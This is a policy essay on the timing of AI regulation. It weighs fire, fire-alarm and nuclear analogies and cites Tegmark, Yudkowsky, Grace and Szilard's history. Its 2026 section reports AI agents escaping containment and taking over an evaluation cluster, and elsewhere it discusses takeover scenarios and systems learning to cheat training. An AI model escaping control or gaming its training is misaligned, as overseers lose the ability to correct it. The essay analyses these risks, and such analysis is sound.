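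Pichai expected a "cat and mouse game" like the one between Gmail's filters and people who send spam. This is a campfire view of AI risk, since a spam message that gets through does limited damage and helps engineers improve the filter. The view is sensible for many deepfakes but would be a poor guide to an attack that disabled all filters of that kind.

The venture capital firm a16z traces worries about killer AI to the Greek myth of Prometheus, who gave humans fire. The myth may well explain why stories about killer AI are popular, but the danger could still be real.

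### Many small hearths

A 2024 essay, *What Managing the Risks of Fire Can Teach Us*, argues that people made fire safe by lighting it in many places, such as homes, forges and lighthouses, so that if one fire went out or got out of control, the others were unaffected. They then developed hearths, firebreaks and firefighting through experience. The essay likewise recommends many different AI systems instead of one dominant system, with safeguards that improve with use. It warns that trying to perfect alignment before allowing wide use could stall innovation and leave society vulnerable to rogue systems.

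Adding hearths to a village reduces one danger and increases another. A village with a single fire is in trouble if the fire goes out or if its owner uses it to control everyone else. More hearths solve both problems, but each one is another place from which an ember can escape. The claim that a runaway fire leaves the others unaffected is true only if the houses can't catch fire. London had thousands of hearths in 1666, and a fire that began in one bakery destroyed most of the old city.

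A supporter of the essay could answer that other AI systems would serve as the fire brigade. They could find and repair weak software before an attacker arrived, so each ember would light fewer new ones. That could well happen, but whether adding AI systems mainly adds embers or firefighters depends on whether attackers find weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them, which we can't learn from the history of hearths.

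The essay also calls for shared norms, regulation and international safety agreements. It differs from the children's story mainly on timing. It favors using AI widely and developing safeguards along the way, whereas the girl in the field wants everyone to stop first.

### Learning from mistakes

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks people made fire safe by learning from experience, but that this method will fail for sufficiently powerful AI. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), he wrote that people "messed up with fire" and then invented fire extinguishers, and did the same with cars and seat belts. He argued that even one mistake with nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI is unacceptable, so people have to get it right the first time. He compared AI safety research to the work of the Apollo engineers, who listed everything that could go wrong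 before sending anybody to the Moon.

People can learn from a mistake only if some of them survive it and have enough time to act on the lesson before the next one. This was usually true of fire. If the first serious accident with a technology is unrecoverable, the rules must be ready before it happens. In the terms used earlier, *H* is the date of that accident, and work on the rules must begin at least *L* before it.

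In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark gives a general version of the argument. He says that as technologies become more powerful, the harm from a single accident eventually outweighs all their benefits, and so society spends more on the safety of nuclear reactors than on that of mousetraps. The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed the book in *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*, doubts that there is any general trend towards needing more precautions in advance. He thinks nuclear power is a particularly bad example, because excessive precautionary regulation arguably killed it. He says that technology has mostly advanced gradually, and that it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems and then prevent similar ones.

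Hanson also objects that the book's main danger depends on an AI system that improves itself extremely quickly. In Tegmark's opening story, a system redesigns its own software four times in five hours, and its owners take over the world within months. Hanson finds little argument in the book that a simple design capable of this exists, or that one team would discover it well before everyone else. The nearest precedent he can think of is early humans, who gained the ability to talk, reason and copy one another, and they needed roughly a million years to take over.

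Hanson is right that one can't assume a single mistake would be fatal. That claim is in dispute, and comparing AI to nuclear weapons doesn't prove it. But Tegmark's point about mistakes requires only an accident that people can't reverse, not a takeover within months. A slow accident can also be irreversible if nobody notices it, or if too many people depend on the system for it to be switched off.

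Someone could accept Tegmark's argument and still think it too early for a law regulating all AI, perhaps because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he said he was advocating faster safety research, not slower AI research. His 2017 article did ask for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, but for AI in general, preparing in advance chiefly meant funding research.

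### What is growing?

Buchanan and Imbrie, who compare AI to fire in their 2022 book *The New Fire*, both worked for the United States government when it came out, one on science policy at the White House and the other at the State Department. In *Forget robots taking jobs, these researchers compare AI to fire*, a summary of the book, they reject the usual comparison with electricity as "far too rosy". Fire allows for more outcomes, since people can manage it well, deploy it too quickly and lose control, or deliberately use it as a weapon.

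They also compare AI's progress with a wildfire, which burns more each second than it did the second before. More data, better algorithms and more powerful chips together make AI's capabilities increase rapidly.

Buchanan and Imbrie use the growing fire to represent AI's ability, which developers increase on purpose, while the parables use it to represent the damage after something has escaped. Either can happen without the other. An AI system could become a hundred times better at designing medicines without anything spreading by itself, and a fairly simple computer worm can spread around the world in a day. Someone who hears that AI is like a wildfire may easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

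Fast progress matters for timing because it may bring forward the point at which a contained danger starts to spread. If each new generation of systems throws off more embers on average, legislators have to plan for the conditions that will exist when the law takes effect. A law that takes three years to pass and enforce will apply to systems that didn't exist when legislators drafted it.

Many of the harms Buchanan and Imbrie describe look more like campfires. Amazon built a program to screen job applications, found that it discriminated against women, and scrapped it. Another program was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, but it learned to recognise which hospital had taken them, because one hospital had sicker patients. People noticed before anyone used it on patients. Such mistakes can seriously harm the people they affect, and Buchanan and Imbrie warn that nobody knows how many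 go undetected. But one biased hiring program doesn't cause another, so a late rule still protects later applicants.

Their examples from computer security are closer to grass fires. Some of the most powerful cyberattacks in history were largely automated and caused tens of billions of dollars in damage, and they expect AI to take this further. But those attacks ended, and their victims mostly recovered. An argument for having rules in place before any escape requires harm that both spreads and can't be undone, and a costly cyberattack by itself shows only that harm can spread.

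### What fire leaves out

The image of a grass fire makes three features of a danger easy to grasp: a threshold that people can cross without noticing, many people who can each start a disaster, and irreversible damage. A listener may conclude that AI has all three, but the image is not evidence that it has any of them.

Fire also has no goals, so an ember doesn't look for dry grass or wait until the watchman is asleep. Malicious people do look for weak points and wait for the right moment, and an AI system that had learned to pursue an aim of its own might too. This weakens the calculation about firebreaks, because a barrier that stops one random ember in five may stop almost nothing that can search for the gap. The difference makes AI sound worse than fire, but only for AI systems that pursue goals after they escape. A system that merely malfunctions is easier to contain than fire if shutting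 down its computer stops it.

Scientists also understand the physics of fire well. A fire service can measure wind and moisture, and close a forest to campers on dangerous days. Nobody can yet measure the danger from AI in a comparable way. The children in the parable were in much the same position, since they had never seen a field burn. But the listener knows that dry grass burns, so the girl is obviously right from the start. A fair version would leave the listener unsure whether the field was dry, or have the girl first give the same warning about ninety wet fields.

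People who use fire as an image of doom tend to forget that firebreaks work. Clearing a strip of earth doesn't require giving up fire or predicting the next ember. For AI, the equivalents might be separating important computer systems from one another or repairing widely used software. A government could begin this work before deciding whether AI's dangers are the spreading kind, because most of it would also help against ordinary criminals.

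Nobody in the children's story profits from the grass, but companies do profit from AI, including by connecting it to more of the economy, which is rather like planting grass between the houses. Power companies, whose lines can start wildfires, are a closer match than children with sticks. If AI companies gain from every new connection while other people bear most of the loss, asking the companies to be careful is unlikely to be enough. That is a reason to regulate them, and it becomes a reason to regulate early if they also grow more powerful as AI spreads, as Collingridge's account of entrenched technologies suggests.

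Companies can also profit from the warnings. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez mention the computer scientist Cal Newport's phrase for this, "doom trolling". A company that says its product could kill everyone is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. They point out, though, that a self-interested warning can still be about a real danger, like the wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

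### Goats instead of grass

Ravetz and colleagues propose calling AI "feral", by which they mean something that was once tame, slipped out of control and became worse than wild. They compare it to the goats that settlers brought to islands, where the goats escaped and destroyed the vegetation.

Goats let loose on an island are in some ways a better analogy for AI than fire. They act for themselves when they look for food, and they had an owner, so people can ask who was responsible for their escape. They also take years to strip an island, with no single moment at which everything is lost. Early on, a few people can round them up, but later there are too many goats and too little left to save. Anyone who pictures AI this way would still want to act early, but would expect to have much more time than a fire allows.

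Their main historical example is the printing press. Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books, and is best remembered for a Latin Bible. Within decades, printers were producing cheap pamphlets, Martin Luther was using them to spread his attack on the Church, and religious reform was feeding political revolt. Rulers eventually brought the press under control, and King James I of England commissioned a Bible of his own. The story is hopeful because the disorder ended, but about 94 years passed between Luther's theses in 1517 and the King James Bible in 1611, and Europe fought religious wars in between. A government could safely take that long to control AI only if the danger developed slowly.

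The proposal differs most from the fire stories on control. Ravetz and his co-authors argue that trying to control a feral system can make it more dangerous. For example, a hurried patch to an AI system might move its bad behaviour somewhere less visible, while the tests it now passes give everyone false confidence. They recommend treating weak signals as possible evidence, bringing in outside critics, rehearsing scenarios that the usual risk models omit, and choosing measures that people can monitor and reverse.

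This is good advice for a regulator who doesn't know which kind of field it is facing. Reversible measures avoid most of the sunk cost that favoured waiting in Pindyck's model, and they let a government act on a weak signal before the field has burned. But small, cautious experiments suit goats better than they suit a fire that doubles every few minutes. A government that relied on them would also need a stronger power already in law, such as the authority to order a system shut down, because it might not have time to legislate after the small measures failed.

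## Fire alarms and warning shots: waiting for a signal

Most governments would rather wait for a sign that the danger from AI is real than make rules before anyone has seen harm. That sign could be a fire alarm, a signal that makes everyone realize at the same moment that they should act. It could also be a warning shot, an incident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to recover from.

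A fire alarm can work without hurting anyone, whereas a warning shot may hurt many people and still not convince everyone else of the danger. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. Its example of an alarm is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medal would work as an alarm only if people had already agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but people had not agreed on this.

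### The smoke-filled room

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in questionnaires in a small room, some alone and some in groups of three. After a few minutes, white smoke came through a vent in the wall and kept coming until it filled the room, while the psychologists watched through a one-way mirror.

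According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75 percent of the students who sat alone reported the smoke within four minutes. Only one of the eight groups of three did, and in five of the groups nobody ever reported it. If each member of a group had acted like the students who sat alone, at least one of the three would have reported the smoke 98 percent of the time. Yudkowsky adds that students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10 percent of the time.

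People in a group look at one another to judge whether smoke is dangerous. Because they are all trying to look calm, they see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Yudkowsky puts more weight on embarrassment, because nobody wants to run from something that turns out to be steam. Better evidence about AI risk might correct pluralistic ignorance, but people who fear embarrassment also need to know that others won't laugh at them.

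Later research supports the effect, within limits. The textbook cites a 2011 review of more than 105 studies, which found that people help more when fewer others are present, but that the difference shrinks when the need for help is obvious. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular myths, describes 2019 research on real public conflicts, in which bystanders almost always helped. A street fight is harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke from a vent is. The experiment is therefore a guide to AI only while the signs of danger are ambiguous, and Yudkowsky argues that they will stay ambiguous until the end.

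### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. He considers it weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, because he can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a fire.

Yudkowsky thinks nothing will serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. One reason is that even inventors often can't tell how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that an expert who can't yet see how to do something feels much the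 same whether it is two years away or fifty.

Engineers also judge how far away advanced AI is by how hard their own work is. But work at the frontier is always hard, because companies don't pay high salaries for what a student could do in a week. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

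At one conference, he heard a panel of well-known researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they gave two answers: a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A recent program had scored 50 to 60 percent on these puzzles, and the researcher who named them was confident that none would reach 80 or 90. Within months one reached 70, so the prediction still stood but looked much less safe.

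People can also explain away any milestone. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Leading scientists had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI seemed clever in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these signs would come only just before AGI arrived, so anyone who waited for scientists to agree that it was near would wait too long.

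His essay, however, is about when to start alignment research, and a law may take much less time. He borrows Stuart Russell's example that if people knew aliens would land in thirty years, they should start thinking about it today. But with thirty years' notice, a government that needs three years to pass a law could wait. The argument applies to legislation only because nobody knows whether we have thirty years or three before advanced AI arrives.

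It also relies on examples of technologies that arrived sooner than experts expected. Fusion power, by contrast, has taken longer than they predicted. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he claims only that expert confidence is a poor guide to timing, but that claim is no evidence that AGI is close.

### People build fire alarms

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that even fires don't really have alarms of this sort. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rings as well. The person alone jumps up to investigate, but the people sitting with calm actors stay in the room. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do, and respond quickly when a person in a vest tells them to go.

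Grace also lists dangers that people acted on without a moment of general agreement. A few scientists worried that chemicals in spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, others investigated, and several countries banned the chemicals after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Concern about splicing DNA also began with a few people and grew until biologists held a conference on it at Asilomar in California, although other scientists objected until the end. She thinks people usually handle threats this way. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, somebody else goes to look, and the worry grows or fades. In her view, people still act despite the fear of looking foolish, though it slows them down.

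Grace is right that people can act without an alarm, but they may not act in time. Governments agreed on the international ozone treaty in 1987, thirteen years after chemists published the hypothesis. That was soon enough because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer could recover.

Her most useful point for legislators is that people build fire alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the alarm rings largely because someone in authority decided long ago that they must. That person could set the policy without looking frightened because there was no fire at the time.

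A parliament could do the same for AI. For example, it could pass a law requiring any developer whose AI agent breaks into another company's computers to suspend the agent and hand over the records within a day. Most of *L*, the time it takes to get a rule written and enforced, would then have passed before the signal came.

### Waiting for smaller failures

Someone who expects no fire alarm can still expect warning shots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that merely annoying machines will come first, then grumpy ones, then less intelligent and belligerent ones, all before anyone builds a brilliant and hostile one. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), quotes Brooks with approval and expects people to see any new security risks long before they arrive. Schneier had just signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics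 and nuclear war, although he doesn't think AI could cause extinction.

Waiting for a warning is justified only if danger increases gradually, weaker machines fail in the same way as stronger ones would, people recognise the failure, and the next stage is far enough away to allow a response. Even if the machines arrive in the order Brooks predicted, the belligerent ones will come too late to serve as a warning if the dangerous ones follow within a year and passing a law takes three.

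Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn the right lesson even from a loud warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down, and so a survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

Suppose a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger was bad people, so they had to build better AI quickly to defend against them. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a cleverer AI would have noticed the trick.

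Small warnings can also make people harder to alarm. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same supplement, describes researchers as "inoculated" because they have already seen early signs in unimpressive systems that threatened nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that when an AI tries a little harder to escape, it won't be news.

Some writers contrast AI with the Apollo 1 spacecraft, in which a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky cooling line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, usually without finding out exactly what went wrong.

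Yudkowsky and Soares use Covid as an example of a warning that didn't produce the obvious response. Before the pandemic, experts already worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even the possibility should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 this research was still largely unrestricted.

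After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock helps only if people have already prepared the right response. Their conclusion is convincing, and it doesn't depend on their more doubtful claim that the most dangerous systems would give no warning. An AI somewhere between weak and unstoppable could overestimate its chances, try to escape and fail, which would be a warning.

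### What happened in 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face, which became public in July 2026, is the closest thing so far to one of Brooks's belligerent machines. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and took over the computer cluster running their evaluation.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, treats the incident as a serious warning. In a summary published with Christiano's November lectures, the host, Rob Wiblin, writes that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and that the main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

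In *Some of All Fears*, Andrew Sharp (2026) dismissed a popular retelling of the incident as a "viral, sci-fi rendition". He called anxiety about AI rational, but thought the previous ten days of public discussion had been absurd and irresponsible.

The two missing elements matter because an agent that doesn't resist is much easier to switch off. Christiano still worries because he thinks current training produces systems that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, later agents might come to treat their supervisors as obstacles. The incident shows that agents can escape and take over computers, but not that they will acquire this motive.

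The widest public alarm came in September, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Jacob Coxon, 27, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". The article notes that none of these claims was new and suggests that Coxon's posts may have been a final straw.

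These events support parts of both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's. Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would have little to do with how close AGI really was, and a resignation is weak evidence about that. He was also right that people would still disagree. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders sincerely believe their warnings, but says their sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe the warnings.

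But Yudkowsky also expected prestigious heads of AI research groups to keep mocking such fears, whereas by 2026 some of the loudest warnings came from inside the leading companies. Politicians began to respond without general agreement, much as Grace would have expected. Karpf is right that sincerity proves little, but the Hugging Face incident is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

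In October AI produced a surge of new mathematics, which Christiano thinks surpassed the advances of the previous decade. BetaKit (2026), a Canadian technology news site, quotes him calling it "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. Nobody was hurt, so by the definition used here it was closer to smoke under the door than to a warning shot. He was alarmed that the same thing could happen in machine learning, where AI systems would then speed up the development of their successors.

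People could explain this away as they did Deep Blue, by saying that mathematics turned out to suit machines because a computer can check a proof. Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but he notes that it also attracts more money and attention. He sees a material risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 18 months. If he is right and a law takes 3 years to pass, even 18 months is too short to legislate, which helps to explain why he wants companies to slow down now.

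### Three Mile Island

Hinton thinks governments may not regulate AI properly until there is a serious incident. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reports that he compared such an incident, perhaps an AI-enabled attack on banks or power stations, with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and the accident had no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

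The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, then issued no new operating licences for nearly a year. It required better training, clearer control rooms and stronger emergency plans, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. But the United States didn't ban nuclear power or pass a new basic law to govern it. A presidential inquiry recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single head, but this didn't happen. Most other reactors kept running, and the undamaged one at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985.

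The commission could act within months because Congress had already created it, in 1974, and given it power over every reactor's licence. The United States has no such regulator for AI, so an AI incident of the same size would probably take much longer to produce binding rules.

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, the same kind of valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send new instructions to plant operators. It had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The lesser failure came first, as Brooks would have expected, but the operators who could have used the warning never received it.

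### What a false alarm costs

Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, thinks the danger lies in reacting too fast. He argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with AI, because it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence rather than one thing that needs one comprehensive law. He cites President Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, as unlikely allies on this point. (Khan's post also supported new efforts alongside the old laws.)

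Existing law may be enough for a faulty medical program, which a medical regulator can deal with. It is less suited to an AI agent that breaks into several companies in one night, since prosecutors usually act after the damage is done.

Roger Bate's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* gives a fuller version of the Covid comparison. Bate was used to false alarms about technology, such as the fear that railways would cause mental breakdowns. During the pandemic he saw governments impose extreme measures based on worst-case models, treat dissent as a moral failing, and let emergency rules become long-term policy. He fears they would handle AI the same way.

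Bate thinks governments did too much about Covid, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they failed to do the obvious thing. Both could be right, since governments closed schools for months but largely left the riskiest virus research alone. A frightened government may choose whatever measure is easiest to order, which is a reason to work out good rules beforehand.

Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* complains that talk of extinction can also distract from smaller dangers but, unlike Lind, calls for new oversight. It compares the present situation to a Manhattan Project contracted out to private companies, with a trillion-dollar prize for the first bomb and no safety rules. On this view, governments can regulate AI without first settling whether it could kill everyone.

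How strong a signal a government should wait for depends on what it would do in response. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, it will cause a loss of *M*, which the precaution has a probability *e* of preventing. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability that the danger is real is greater than *C*/(*e* × *M*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger would cause a loss of 1,000 if real and that any precaution has a one-half chance of preventing it. A reporting rule that costs 1 is worth having if the chance that the danger is real is above 0.2 percent. For a licensing system that costs 20, the threshold is 4 percent, and for a complete halt that costs 300, it is 60 percent. A government can therefore respond to a weak signal with a cheap rule without committing to a halt.

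The calculation stops being useful if people make *M* so large that any rumour of extinction justifies any precaution. A halt could also cause deaths, by delaying medicines or by giving the lead to a less careful developer, so the calculation should include those risks.

The fire alarm metaphor makes acting early seem like a minor inconvenience. After a false alarm, people stand in a car park for ten minutes and go back to work, so even frequent false alarms do little harm. The comparison is fair for a temporary reporting rule but poor for a year-long halt to AI development.

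Even alarms that do little harm become less effective with repetition. Grace once fled an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she hardly worried about fire. An alarm also does more harm if the emergency never officially ends, as Bate complains happened after Covid. A parliament can limit that harm by giving an emergency rule an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win another vote to keep it.

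## The comparison with nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 was an unusually clear warning of the danger of nuclear weapons. Within months, governments began discussing how to control nuclear technology, but the talks had failed by the end of 1946. People who want early rules for AI draw on this history, as do people who want their own government to build the most powerful AI first.

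For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works to see how researchers use the comparison. She searched scholarly databases and the web for works that mentioned artificial intelligence along with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then went through their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

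The works cover four problem areas: the early years of a powerful new technology, rivalry and strategy between states, international agencies and treaties, and domestic safety rules. Work on domestic safety is fairly new and is mostly about nuclear power rather than weapons. Hatz finds this work quite optimistic.

Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology aren't very alike. It gives people concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It offers cautionary lessons, including cases where a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. It also widens the range of policies people will consider. Serious officials once proposed giving all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss.

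This is a good answer to critics who think that listing differences is enough to dismiss the comparison. But Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without recommending anything, so the 43 were less likely to include someone who concluded that it teaches us nothing. None of the three uses shows when to regulate AI, either. To learn that from nuclear history, one has to assume that secrets leak, rivals catch up and governments negotiate at similar speeds in both cases, which requires the two to be much more alike.

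### Szilard's head start

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released more than one, each reaction could set off more than one other. He saw that this might make a bomb possible, though he didn't know which element would work.

Szilard took out a secret patent in 1934. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of his efforts. She found it unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to alert the military, but it did neither.

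In December 1938, chemists in Germany discovered that neutrons could split uranium, and Szilard's idea of a neutron chain reaction suddenly became obvious. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) counts only two people who had thought of it in the previous six years. After news of the discovery spread in January 1939, three more thought of it independently within about a week. Szilard planned to ask two of them, Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

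In New York, Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller met to decide whether to publish. Fermi wanted to, but he accepted the majority's decision not to. In Paris, Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results, and by 22 April his team had published evidence that uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject, and the war office started a project.

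Szilard therefore had more than five years in which hardly anyone else saw the danger and he couldn't get much support, and then about three months in which secrecy might have contained it. Anyone who hopes to control a dangerous AI method by keeping it secret may have a similarly short time once other researchers know what to look for.

Szilard's later efforts at secrecy helped to keep American results on graphite out of the journals. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and thought it useless for a reactor, so they relied on heavy water, whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that the project was far behind for other reasons.

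His warning to the American government had less effect than is commonly believed. He helped Albert Einstein write the letter that reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, and Roosevelt set up a committee. According to Ord, the programme then made little progress for about three years. When British scientists sent over a report showing that a bomb was practical, the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

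This history supports starting early, because even a correct warning from the most famous scientist in the world can take years to have much effect. It doesn't show how seriously to take a particular warning about AI. The day before Szilard had his idea, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, publicly dismissed the prospect of useful atomic power. An official who heard both men in 1933 would have had little reason to believe Szilard. We remember Szilard because he was right and have mostly forgotten the scientists whose warnings proved wrong.

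Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be "conservative", but they also disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction probably wouldn't happen, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would and taking precautions. Ord heard the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where the conservative assumption for AI researchers was that progress would not be faster than expected, and for safety experts that it would. A minister who asks for a conservative estimate of *H*, the date of unrecoverable harm, could therefore get two very different answers from people who agree on the evidence.

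Ord draws a firmer lesson from Soviet spying, arguing that AI safety research has to happen alongside the rest of AI development. Some people have suggested building more powerful AI first and working on its safety just before it reaches general intelligence. But even with the security at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, important ideas reached the Soviet Union within roughly two months to two years. If AI secrets leak as quickly, a company that stops to work on safety at the last moment will have rivals close behind it.

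### Sixteen months after Hiroshima

Proposals to control nuclear weapons began before anyone had tested one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill rejected the idea. Ord thinks that, in hindsight, Bohr's plan would have risked little, because Soviet spies already had the secrets, although nobody knows whether it would have prevented an arms race.

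The US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* describes a January 1944 letter in which Szilard urged faster work on the atomic bomb. He reasoned that unless somebody used it in the war, the public would not understand its power and would not "pay the price of peace". By July 1945 he was circulating a petition that warned the president against setting a precedent by using the bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the years 1944 to 1951 and find that people seriously considered proposals that would normally have sounded naive. They give two general conditions for this: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. In 1945 people had just lived through a terrible war and were already building new institutions such as the United Nations. The scientists who had made the bomb were also famous, and many campaigned for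 international control.

The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely wrote. It proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and do all the nuclear work that could lead to weapons, while countries could still run power stations. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would have all of them if the system collapsed.

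President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch was a financier who knew little about nuclear technology but was acceptable to Congress. He added swift punishment for violators, which the Soviet Union would not be able to veto. His plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the plan required the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

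The Soviet Union replied in June 1946 with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty, without inspections the United States considered adequate. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect blocked it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb, and Stalin was already committed to building his own weapon. Many American officials saw no need to hurry. Two science advisers warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was nearly right. But a later military plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956.

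The same crisis led people to take violent proposals seriously. Several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a shock helps only people who have already prepared a response, and the brief opening after Hiroshima suggests that politicians may listen for only a year or so. The same history shows how much faster a single country can act. Congress passed a law on domestic control of atomic energy by August 1946, a year after the bombing, while the international talks were still going nowhere. (The domestic fight made the talks harder, because it used up the scientists' time and divided opinion along party lines.)

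The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason not to make national rules wait for a world agreement. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. RAND researchers whose work Hatz reviews argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other. On this account, some agreements are easier to reach late. But by then five countries had the bomb, and the world had lived through several years of mutual danger. Waiting that long would be dangerous with AI, because its first serious accident might be impossible to recover from.

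### Which year is it?

In *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" If so, everyone has seen the danger, one country is ahead, and its rivals will catch up in about four years. That would make negotiations extremely urgent.

But someone could as easily compare the present to January 1939, when nobody had built a bomb and good physicists disagreed about whether anyone could. The sensible response then would have been to fund research, agree on what to publish and prepare laws. Or they could compare it to 1957, when the technology was already spreading around the world and governments settled for an agency with modest powers, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

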